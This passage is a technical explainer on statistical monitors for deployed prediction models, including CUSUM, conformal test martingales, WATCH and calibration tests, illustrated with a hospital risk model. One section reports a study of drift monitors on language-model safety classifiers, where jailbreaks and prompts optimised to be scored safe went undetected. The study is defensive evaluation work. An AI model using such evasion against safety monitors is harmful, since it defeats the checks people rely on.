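Many hospitals and factories already use Shewhart charts, which, like the simple daily error count, raise an alarm when a plotted figure crosses a fixed limit. The usual limit is three standard deviations from the expected value. At an error rate of 15%, the hospital expects 7.5 errors a day with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the alarm sounds at 16 errors. Each day's result depends only on that day's count.

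The table compares this chart with the CUSUM monitor that has a threshold of 420. All the figures assume independent errors, and those for CUSUM are approximate.

| | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a false alarm at 15% | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| Delay after a rise to 20% | 32 days | 11 days |
| Delay after a rise to 25% | 6.1 days | 3 days |
| Delay after a rise to 40% | 1.1 days | 1 day |

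CUSUM's advantage comes from adding up weak evidence over time. At an error rate of 20%, the hospital expects ten errors a day and no single day is likely to look alarming, whereas at 40% it expects 20 and almost any day is enough to raise an alarm. The chart's longer wait for a false alarm explains little of the difference, because giving CUSUM the same wait would add less than a day to its delay in detecting a rise to 25%.

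A Shewhart chart is enough when the failures that matter are large and sudden, such as a broken data feed, and the hospital has enough predictions each day for a bad day to stand out. It also needs a reliable estimate of how much the daily error count varies by chance. The chart is easy to explain to ward staff, and anyone can check an alarm by counting the day's errors.

The hospital still has to choose the error rate on which to center the chart. If it chose the normal rate of 10%, the alarm would sound at 12 errors and detect a rise to 25% sooner. But a model running at the tolerated 15% would often set off the alarm, because a chart centered on the normal rate tests for any change in performance rather than for an unacceptable level of errors.

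If a rise to 20% matters, the hospital should at least add a CUSUM, which needs only one multiplication per prediction. The newer guarantees are most useful when the measure is not a count of errors, or when nobody has a trustworthy model of how it normally varies.

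## Testing for a change in the inputs or scores

When outcomes arrive late, a monitor can test whether the latest inputs and risk scores are exchangeable with earlier ones. An alarm from this test means only that the inputs or scores have changed.

### Conformal p-values

The monitor first gives each case a strangeness score. The hospital could use the distance between a patient's measurements and those of the most similar reference patient as this score. It could also use the model's risk score, so that high-risk patients count as strange. Once outcomes arrive, it could use the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. Only this gap can reveal a relationship shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

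A strangeness score means little on its own, so the monitor ranks it among the scores of n reference cases. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, define the conformal p-value as

p = (S + u × T) / (n + 1)

Here S is the number of reference cases stranger than the new one, T is the number of cases equally strange (counting the new one), and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If two of 99 reference patients are stranger than the new patient and none ties, p lies between 0.02 and 0.03.

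If the 100 patients are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, from strangest to least strange. Each rank corresponds to an interval of width 0.01, and u determines a uniformly random point within it, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This holds for any distribution of scores, so the hospital needs no model of its patients. If the hospital adds each patient to the reference set before ranking the next, the p-values are also independent. All of this fails when successive observations depend on each other, as they usually do in real forecast streams.

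### Conformal test martingales

A bettor can now bet that small p-values will turn up too often. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes a bet that multiplies wealth by

εp^(ε−1)

where ε lies between 0 and 1. When p is uniform, this factor averages exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain while the data are exchangeable. The resulting wealth process is a conformal test martingale, and by Ville's inequality an alarm at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

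With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.03 multiplies wealth by 2.89, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.03 in a row raise wealth from 1 to 24, which is enough for an alarm. If nothing had changed, the chance that three given patients would all have p-values of 0.03 or less is about 1 in 37,000.

The same bet loses money quickly on ordinary data. Log-wealth falls by 0.19 per prediction on average, so a starting wealth of 1 typically shrinks to about 0.00006 after one normal day of 50 predictions. A monitor that runs for months therefore has to restart or hold back its bets, as the error-rate tests do.

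This bet also profits only from small p-values. If a software fault replaced every patient's blood pressure with the hospital average, patients would look unusually normal, their p-values would move toward 1, and the bettor would lose. A bet of the form 1 + η(p − 0.5) profits from large p-values when η is positive and from small ones when η is negative. In *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, the software library MAPIE offers a "plug-in" version that estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets on whatever pattern it finds. It reacts to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

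### Contamination of the reference set

Adding each new patient to the reference set makes the p-values independent, but it also weakens the test after a change. Suppose the hospital starts with 50 reference patients, and every later patient is stranger than all 50. The first gets a p-value below 0.02. After 50 such patients, half the reference set is new, and the next patient's p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and about 0.5. After about 106 such patients, or two days, the bettor with ε = 0.5 starts to lose money, although the new patients are still as unlike the original 50 as they were on the first day.

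This problem is worst when the change comes early. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales on data with a harmful change in the mix of two classes. When the change was present from the start, the wealth did not grow, because the data were exchangeable. When it came slightly later, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, even though it cut the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Standard conformal test martingales are also not guaranteed in general to detect a change, however long they run.

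### A fixed reference set with a penalty

The obvious fix is to compare every new patient with the same reference set, but doing this naively causes too many false alarms. If the 50 chosen patients happen to be slightly less strange than average, ordinary new patients will keep getting p-values that are a little too low. A bettor who notices this pattern can build up enough winnings to trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed.

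Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, charge the bettor for this uncertainty. Each step multiplies wealth by

1 + C(η(p − 0.5) − |η|w), with w = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where C is a constant that keeps wealth from going negative and w limits how far the reference set is likely to misstate the true distribution. With δ at 10%, w is 0.12 for 100 reference cases, 0.055 for 500 and 0.039 for 1,000. The bettor can expect to profit only if a shift moves the average p-value away from 0.5 by more than w. Shifts that do so are certain to set off the alarm eventually, which the standard method can't promise.

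If the hospital's reference set is representative, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With δ at 10% and α at 5%, the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%. A hospital that wants 5% overall has to choose smaller values for both, which makes the test slower to detect a change.

Shaer and colleagues tested the method on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and snow. Their score was the entropy of an image classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability across many classes. With 500 or 4,000 reference images, the new method detected the corruption faster than the standard one, but with 100 it did not. At 50 patients a day, the hospital would need ten days to collect 500 reference cases.

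### Predictive rank martingales

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to keep the reference set fixed without paying the penalty. The n reference scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next case falls into slot j is

(1 + number of earlier new cases in slot j) / (n + t)

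where t is the position of the next case in the stream. With three reference patients there are four slots, and the first new patient has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. If that patient lands in the top slot, the next has a 2/5 chance of landing there and a 1/5 chance for each of the others. The first patient's position is evidence that the top slot is wide.

A bettor who gets odds based on these probabilities can't profit from an unlucky reference set, because the odds adjust as the set's peculiarities become apparent. The chance of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over the reference sets the hospital might have drawn, is at most α for any number of reference cases.

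Kuang and Xia compared the methods on small corrupted images, again using entropy as the score. The corruption was present from the first monitored image. The table shows how many images each method needed to raise an alarm in 80% of the trials.

| Reference images | Growing reference set | Fixed set with penalty | Predictive ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
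| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

The penalty greatly weakens a method with so few reference images, which favors methods that avoid it. On simulated data with 1,000 reference cases, the advantage over the method of Shaer and colleagues was smaller, at 10% to 23% fewer observations.

All the methods in the table test for an overall rise or fall in the scores. If the hospital began to receive more patients at both very low and very high risk, the average rank could stay in the middle and these tests would miss the change. Kuang and Xia offer a second bet on movement from the center toward both ends, and a combined version that puts half the starting money on each bet. In three simulations of symmetric change, the combined version detected nearly every shift within 1,000 observations, while the methods in the table detected almost none. On the corrupted images it needed 40, 28 and 26 observations, so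 the wider coverage added little delay.

However, the odds also adjust to a real change. If a shift is present from the start and there are 50 reference patients, the expected profit per bet halves after about 50 new patients. Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on how often any method that works for every distribution can detect a shift, even if it runs forever. If the scores follow a bell curve and shift by half a standard deviation, and false alarms are capped at 5%, the limit is 72% with 20 reference patients and 97% with 50. More new patients can't raise this limit because they add nothing to what the hospital knows about the old distribution.

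### Changes at unknown times

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) deals with changes that follow a long normal period. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses from that period by setting bets below a cutoff to zero, but the operator has to choose the cutoff, and the best choice depends on when the change will come.

Like the lifetime test of Saha and Ramdas, the newer method divides one unit of starting money among bettors who join before each prediction. Each bettor splits its money among cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, favoring the splits that would have earned the most since it joined. The operator chooses only α and δ. Its false-alarm guarantee is the same as that of Shaer and colleagues' method.

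The new method's expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor can avoid this growth if it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In simulations where scores rose by one standard deviation, the older method's median delay was 24 observations when the change was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The new method's delay grew by only two to four observations each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. On corrupted photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, with 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the older one. The older method was faster when only 125 clean images came first.

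Computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of predictions, and memory grows with the square, so running a monitor for two years instead of one takes about four times the memory. The theory covers a single lasting change large enough to overcome the penalty, and excludes changes that come and go.

Neither team tested its method against the other's. For a hospital with only a few days of reference records, predictive ranks look like the better choice, because the penalty in the other two methods would make them miss most shifts. A hospital with 1,000 records that expects to monitor for years has good reason to prefer the method of Liu and colleagues.

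### WATCH

All these methods raise alarms for harmless changes as well as harmful ones. WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to mild input shifts and raise an alarm only for other changes. It runs two conformal test martingales. One, the input monitor, scores each case by its distance from earlier inputs. The other, the main monitor, scores the gap between prediction and outcome, so it can't be updated until the outcome is known.

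When the input monitor finds enough evidence of a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and weights the reference cases accordingly. Suppose 20% of the hospital's reference patients are complex, and the share among new patients rises to 40%. Each complex reference patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each routine one gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

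Suppose also that 30% of complex reference patients and 5% of routine ones had a prediction error above some size, or 10% overall. Without weights, a new patient with an error of that size gets a p-value of about 0.10. With weights, the p-value is

0.2 × 2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 5% = 15%

This matches how often such errors now occur. The p-values remain uniform, and the main monitor stays quiet.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a hypothetical sepsis model whose only input is age. If the hospital begins to see more young adults, whom the reference data cover well, the input monitor reacts but the main one doesn't. If it begins to see patients much older than those in the reference data, weighting can't correct for the change and both monitors react. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children while the patients' age distribution stays the same, only the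 main monitor reacts, which points to a relationship shift.

This diagnosis is useful but can be wrong. If the patients and the disease change together, both monitors react and the rule attributes the change to the inputs alone. A slow input monitor can make an input shift look like a relationship shift. A poor weighting model can also cause an alarm. In one simulation, weights from logistic regression led to an alarm that weights from a neural network avoided. The diagnosis also doesn't identify which input changed or how much of the lost performance that change explains.

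WATCH also defines harm differently from the hospital. Prinster and colleagues apply WATCH to predictors that give a range or set of outcomes, and they count an input shift as benign if the sets can still contain the true outcome at the promised rate, such as 90%. If the share of complex patients rose to 80%, the yes-or-no error rate would climb to 25%, but the main monitor would not raise an alarm if its weights were accurate. A hospital with a 15% limit therefore needs to monitor its error rate as well.

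In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 cases. The prediction ranges stayed reliable, so no alarm was necessary. A standard conformal test martingale still raised one, while WATCH adapted and narrowed its ranges. In another experiment, they brightened some of the images that a classifier received. The standard method raised an alarm even at the mildest level of brightening, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe.

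They also measured the average number of cases between a relationship shift and the alarm. In the table, the first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two have an average run length of 20,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods tracked how often the true outcome fell outside the predicted range.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test | WATCH with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with restarts |
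|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but most of that advantage disappeared with restarts. The standard conformal test martingale was about as fast as WATCH in every case, so weighting prevents unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection.

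The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution. While reviewing the proof with the AI model Claude Opus 5, Prinster and colleagues found that this is false, and gave an example with three observations in which a bettor gains 8.3% on average even though the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem adds a condition that WATCH's null hypothesis meets.

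Once WATCH starts adapting, it keeps its reference set fixed and applies no penalty, so it can raise the false alarms that Shaer and colleagues describe. Its guarantee then holds strictly only if the reference set exactly matches the true distribution, and even a large set only approximates that distribution.

### A test on safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared several monitors on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

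The main monitor was a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores and that of the reference scores. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on harmless streams. All 800 test runs eventually raised an alarm. In 694 of them, the first alarm came after the change and the matching harmless stream raised none. The average delay with the 100-score window was about 40 prompts. False-alarm rates on harmless streams ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

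Leong also tried a conformal test martingale that used the bet εp^(ε−1) with ε = 0.3 and started a new bettor at every prompt, keeping the latest 50. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% for every classifier, without separate tuning. However, Leong drew the harmless streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference set, which makes the result look better than it would on fresh data. The method also has no proven guarantee over long runs.

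The martingale did much worse than the KS test when the new prompts made up only part of the traffic. The table shows the share of streams in which each monitor detected the change, for the two classifiers that are large language models. The new prompts entered gradually over 50 steps.

| Final share of new prompts | Llama Guard, martingale | Llama Guard, KS | ShieldGemma, martingale | ShieldGemma, KS |
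|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 73% | 7% | 67% |
| 20% | 13% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The size of the bet explains much of this. With 500 reference scores, the smallest possible p-value in Leong's version is about 0.004, which multiplies wealth by 14. An ordinary prompt typically multiplies it by 0.6. The bettor therefore breaks even only if about 16% of prompts get the smallest p-value, or a larger share if their p-values are less extreme. With ε = 0.7 the break-even share would be about 4%, but a large, sudden change would take longer to detect. The result is a reason for caution about this bet, not about conformal test martingales in general.

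The amount of reference data can change which test performs better. Leong reported in an earlier version of the study that a different betting test, which tracks the average score, was better than KS at detecting small shares of new prompts. Leong withdrew the claim after noticing that the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS test only 100. When both used 500 and new prompts made up 30% of the traffic, KS took 72 steps on average to detect the change, and the betting test took 123.

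These figures don't measure a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would set off the alarm. It is more serious if the classifier is wrong and no alarm goes off. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an attacker had optimized to make one classifier score them as safe. The scores looked normal, so the monitor on that classifier failed to detect the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

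Harmless variety can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary questions with computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A hospital that builds its reference set from one ward but monitors every ward should expect the same problem.

The study also tested the kind of weighting that WATCH relies on, which failed for three of the four classifiers. Leong described each prompt by hundreds or thousands of numbers taken from inside the classifier. With so many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, the weighting model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, and it gave every reference case the same minimum weight. The weights then carried no information, but no error message appeared. When Leong compressed the description to 32 numbers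 and retested only one type of shift, the share of prediction sets containing the correct label rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. An operator who uses weighting should therefore check that the weights differ from case to case.

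## Monitoring when successive observations depend on each other

In a test of exchangeability, any pattern in the order of the data is evidence of change. But a forecaster's errors often follow a pattern even when nothing is wrong. For example, a glucose forecaster may make larger errors after meals than overnight, so its large errors come in runs. Those runs can trigger a false alarm in a monitor that assumes exchangeable errors.

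### Why forecast errors come in runs

Errors can follow trends and cycles in the data. If an electricity forecaster misjudges weekends, its errors rise every Saturday and fall every Monday. The errors in the hospital's predictions might rise for several weeks during a flu season and then return to normal.

Overlap between forecasts can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a glucose forecaster predicts the next hour's 12 readings and issues a new forecast every five minutes. The operator scores each forecast by summing its 12 squared errors. Successive forecasts share 11 of their 12 readings, so one unexpected snack can worsen up to 12 scores in a row.

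If the errors on individual readings are independent, the scores of two m-step forecasts that start k steps apart have a correlation of (m − k)/m, which falls to zero once k reaches m. For the glucose forecaster, the correlation is 0.92 between neighboring scores and zero between scores an hour apart. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, since exchangeability requires every pair to have the same joint distribution.

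Predictors that assess the same patient repeatedly have a similar problem. If a model predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next eight hours, consecutive predictions have seven of those hours in common, so one missed case can produce eight wrong predictions in a row. The hospital's model largely avoids this because it makes only one prediction per patient.

A predictor that keeps learning adds another kind of dependence, because each error changes its later forecasts. Its scores may drift for a long time while its internal estimates settle, even if the data are stable.

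Dependence makes bets on conformal p-values unfair. Three p-values of 0.03 in a row, which were enough for an alarm in the earlier example, would almost never occur by chance in exchangeable data. With the overlapping glucose forecasts, one very high score makes the next two likely to be very high as well, so the bettor can win three times on a single event. By a rough calculation, the chance of three such p-values in a row is above 1%.

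### Alarms in all 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often this happens on real data. They ran three general-purpose forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public data streams. Two streams came from electricity transformers, and the others recorded weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each model predicted the next 96 steps.

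The models stayed fixed, while an adapter learned from recent errors and corrected the models' forecasts. The adapter was a Kalman filter, a standard method that tracks the uncertainty of each estimate and adjusts the estimate more when that uncertainty is high. A conformal test martingale monitored the adapter's errors, comparing each score with the previous 250. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20 (the 5% level) and then restarted.

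Han and Qu ran three versions of the system. The full version made the adapter react faster after each alarm, and it also clipped or skipped isolated extreme errors. The second version only clipped or skipped those errors. The third attached the same monitor to a simpler adapter that learned by gradient descent.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs (five streams × three models × three versions × three random seeds). If the scores had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs with an alarm would have been at most about seven. The median run had its first alarm after 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

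The monitor's construction does not explain this. When Han and Qu fed it independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, even over 52,117 steps. They then ran the full system on simulated data with no drift, made up of a smooth fixed pattern plus independent noise. Each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps. Since the data had not drifted, the system's own scores must have violated exchangeability.

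Switching to CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors did not help either. When Han and Qu replayed the p-values through them, both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried, up to 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts produced a median of 320 alarms per run, when one to five would be normal. E-detectors still require each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and bets on dependent p-values do not meet that requirement.

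Some of the alarms may have been correct, since electricity use and traffic can change over months, so the result is not a false-alarm rate of 100%. Han and Qu call the streams "clean" because they added no artificial faults, and do not claim that the streams were stable. The 135 runs are also far from independent, since they all come from the same five streams. Still, if a monitor raises dozens of alarms on every stream, an operator cannot use it to tell which one needs attention.

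### How the automatic response made forecasts worse

In the full version, each alarm increased the filter's uncertainty, so it reacted more strongly to the latest errors. The alarm also raised the filter's assumed rate of change tenfold, an increase that faded over 50 steps. Both adjustments were meant to help the adapter follow a real change.

On the weather stream, the response made an episode of high errors much worse. Even without a monitor, the adapter's errors rose shortly after step 18,400, ending in a very large error at step 18,536. With the monitor running, a new alarm came every five to ten steps during the episode, so the increase never had time to fade. For TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at step 18,536 reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the adapter alone. For the other two models, the error grew so large that all six runs hit a preset limit and stopped.

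Han and Qu traced these failures to the reset of the filter's uncertainty, because increasing the rate of change alone never caused one. The failures also depended on an unrealistic setup in which the adapter received all 96 outcomes immediately after each forecast. When the outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run hit the limit, but the full version still ended with a larger error than the unmonitored adapter for all three models.

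The response did not help even with real changes. In simulations with sudden shifts, the full version took 140 steps on average to recover, compared with 117 for the adapter alone.

Limiting the influence of extreme errors helped. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the outcomes with isolated spikes, error on one transformer stream rose by 332% for the unprotected adapter and by 15% with clipping and skipping alone. A fixed cutoff with no martingale kept the rise to 5% or less on every stream, so this protection did not need an anytime-valid test.

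### Which kind of dependence caused the alarms

In an October 2026 follow-up, Han and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They replayed scores through the textbook martingale, which never restarts and keeps adding to its reference set, and changed one element of the system at a time.

| Source of the scores | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Simulation without drift, adapter learns the noise level | 60 of 60 |
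| Same simulation, noise level held fixed | 1 of 60 |
| Perfect simulated forecasts, overlapping outcomes | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Perfect simulated forecasts, fresh outcomes each time | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Real streams, with the adapter | 180 of 180 |
| Real streams, without the adapter | 45 of 45 |

The top two rows show why alarms occurred in the drift-free simulation. The adapter's initial noise estimate was far too high, which made the early scores small. As the estimate improved, the scores rose, so each new score looked unusual compared with the earlier ones. When the adapter had 2,000 steps instead of 500 to settle before monitoring began, none of 60 runs had an alarm.

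The middle rows isolate the effect of overlap. The forecasts in these rows were as good as possible, so their errors were only unpredictable noise. Neighboring forecasts shared 95 of 96 outcomes, and this overlap alone set off the alarm in nearly every run.

Neither cause fully explains the alarms on the real streams. Holding the noise level fixed did not stop them, and the forecasting models' own errors set off alarms even without an adapter. Han and colleagues also scored each of the 96 forecast steps separately, which removes the direct overlap, but between 21 and 90 of the 90 runs still had an alarm, depending on the step. Overlap accounted for nearly all the alarms on the traffic stream, while alarms on the weather stream continued at every step.

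Raising the alarm threshold from 20 to one million did not solve the problem, as all 90 runs in one comparison still had alarms. A bet with ε = 0.1, which gains wealth only from very small p-values, reduced the number to 5 of 90. But its wealth fell so far on ordinary data that it could not have recovered in time to detect a real change, so the absence of an alarm may not mean that the data are stable.

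### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy for overlap is to use only forecasts whose outcomes do not overlap. For the glucose forecaster, that means one score an hour, or 24 a day instead of 288. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the false-alarm guarantee for perfect forecasts with independent noise. On the real streams, using every 96th score triggered an alarm in 3% to 4% of replays, compared with 63% to 67% for the same number of consecutive scores. The alarm rate remained a problem on the weather stream, at 13% to 19%.

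In live use, this kind of thinning reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. Most of the improvement came from giving the monitor 1/96 as many chances to raise an alarm, since the number of alarms per score fell by only 42% in one setting and 17% in another. Thinning also delays detection. On the weather data, the monitor would get one score every 16 hours instead of every ten minutes.

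Another remedy is to monitor the errors of a frozen copy of the model. After Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, an e-detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised none on the unaltered streams over the same period. The same detector raised no alarms when applied to the adapter's errors. Because the observations are dependent, the e-detector still has no guaranteed average run length, so an operator would have to check on past data how often it raises false alarms.

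Dropping the adapter may be simpler. When outcomes arrived as late as they would in practice, the adapter's forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. An operator should check that the updates improve the forecasts before building a monitor for a predictor that updates itself.

### Betting against the predictor's own forecasts

A predictor that states probabilities allows a test that doesn't need exchangeability. Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 10% risk of deteriorating, and a bettor thinks the risk is 20%. If the patient deteriorates, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.20/0.10 = 2. If not, it is multiplied by 0.80/0.90 = 0.889. When the forecast is right, the average multiplier is

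0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.889 = 1

so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the true risk is 20%, log-wealth grows on average by

0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln 0.889 ≈ 0.044 per forecast

and reaching a wealth of 20 takes about ln 20 / 0.044 ≈ 67 forecasts, or less than a day and a half at 50 a day.

The forecasts can differ from patient to patient. For example, the bettor could always double the odds implied by the model. A forecast of 2% would become a bet on 3.9%, and a forecast of 40% a bet on 57%. Each bet is fair if the model's forecast for that patient is correct, so the bettor's wealth combines evidence from patients with very different risks.

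Outcomes can follow any pattern in time as long as the forecasts account for it. Suppose an infection spreads on a ward, and one patient's deterioration raises the next patient's risk from 10% to 30%. If the model raises its forecast to 30%, the bets remain fair. If it stays at 10%, the bettor can profit, and the resulting alarm correctly signals a wrong forecast. A test of exchangeability could raise an alarm in either case.

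The late-change problem also arises when observations are dependent, and CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts solve it in the same way. Their guaranteed average run length still holds because each bet is fair given the past observations.

Like any check of calibration, the test can miss a model that gives every patient the average risk.

### Forecasts of a whole distribution

Glucose and inflation can take any value in a range, so a probabilistic forecast of either is a distribution. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, test such forecasts by recording where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution, a value called the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, if a forecast gives a 90% chance of a glucose reading below 180 and the reading is 180, the PIT is 0.9.

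If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, and for forecasts one step ahead they are also independent of each other. The bettor can therefore use the same kinds of bet as with conformal p-values, but each observation is compared with its own forecast instead of with earlier cases. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecasts are too low, and too many near both ends mean that the forecast distributions are too narrow.

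Checking PIT values as they arrive can reveal failures that a yearly review would miss. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts are biased in one direction for half a year and in the opposite direction for the next half. The PIT values for the full year may still look uniform.

Forecasts that look more than one period ahead need an adjustment. Suppose an economist issues a 12-month inflation forecast every month. A sudden jump in energy prices will spoil several forecasts made before anyone could have known about it. Even a perfect forecaster will have such runs of misses, so multiplying all the bets together would give too many false alarms.

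Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, apply a solution that Arnold and colleagues developed. It splits the forecasts into 12 streams, one for each calendar month. Within a stream, each outcome is known before the economist makes the next forecast, so the bets can be multiplied safely. The monitor records the highest wealth each stream has reached and averages those 12 figures. For forecasts h steps ahead, the alarm threshold is

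(e × ln h) / α

where e is about 2.718. With h = 12 and α = 5%, the average has to reach about 135 instead of 20. Each stream also receives only one forecast a year, so detection can take many years unless the forecasts are badly wrong. An alternative method redefines the bets so that Ville's inequality applies directly, but Grob and colleagues note that it can be very conservative.

They tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland at horizons from one month to a year. The failures were concentrated in particular periods. Bayesian vector autoregressions, a family of statistical models, tended to give distributions that were too narrow, and failed most clearly in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Simple benchmarks, such as assuming no change in inflation, were generally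 well calibrated. Tests on the full record often missed failures that the sequential test found.

### Predictors that give a range of probabilities

A developer who estimates a risk from limited data may prefer to state a range, such as 8% to 12%. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, show how to monitor a predictor that gives such ranges. A bet is fair if its expected multiplier is at most 1 for every probability in the range.

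Suppose the bettor again thinks the risk is 20%. The closest value in the range is 12%, so an event multiplies wealth by 0.20/0.12 = 1.67, and a non-event multiplies it by 0.80/0.88 = 0.909. The average multiplier is 1 if the true risk is 12% and 0.97 if it is 8%. If the true risk is 20%, reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 116 forecasts, compared with 67 when the forecast is exactly 10%. If the range were 5% to 20%, it would include a true risk of 20%, and no fair bet would make money on average.

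As long as the true probability stays within the range, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however the true probability varies from step to step. The guarantee therefore requires neither exchangeability nor a stable environment.

The main theorem of Kurečka and colleagues concerns predictors with a finite number of possible outcomes, whose sets of distributions have flat sides and finitely many corners. Upper and lower limits on each probability produce such a set. They prove that for any monitor that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α, some betting monitor has the same guarantee and raises its alarm at least as early on every sequence of observations that the predictor allows. A designer can therefore consider only betting monitors without weakening the guarantee or delaying the alarm, but the theorem does not provide a way to choose the bets.

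A simulation of an agent on a line of 13 cells shows why the choice of bets matters. Under the model, each move left or right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. The model omits a wind that makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. The agent tries to go left nine times out of ten. The table gives the average time to an alarm.

| Information the bets use | Steps to an alarm |
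|---|---|
| A separate estimate for each cell and move | 2,100 |
| Only the probability the model gave to each outcome | 1,200 |
| That probability and the agent's position | 350 |
| The true effect of the wind, as an ideal reference | 130 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to learn the wind's effect again in every cell. The monitor that uses only predicted probabilities can't detect the wind at all if the agent tries left and right equally often, because the model's errors cancel and outcomes it rated at 25% still happen 25% of the time overall. Similarly, if the hospital's model overstated the risk for men and understated it for women, its forecasts could look correct overall, and only a bettor who used the patient's sex would profit.

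Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that divides its starting money among 300 randomly chosen betting rules. They prove that the log-wealth of an ideal version with infinitely many rules falls behind that of the best single rule by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. The rules that fit the data soon hold most of the money, so nobody has to choose the best one in advance.

The tests covered 925 combinations of a simulated environment and a model, with 300 runs of each. In the 148 combinations where the model was correct, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm. In the rest, an ideal monitor that was given the truth detected the mismatch in 210,221 runs. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the version that used predicted probabilities in a fixed formula and 21.5% for the one with separate estimates. However, every mismatch was present from the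 first step, so the tests did not cover mismatches that begin after the model has been correct for a long time. To use the method on glucose readings, an operator would have to sort them into a finite number of bands.

### Predictors that give only a point forecast

To set fair odds from a point forecast, a monitor needs a further assumption about how large the errors should be. If a model predicts a glucose reading of 140 and the reading is 170, the miss of 30 could be routine or almost impossible, and the forecast alone is not enough to determine which.

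Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, take that information from past errors. Their CUSUM monitor adds up

(e − μ)² − σ²

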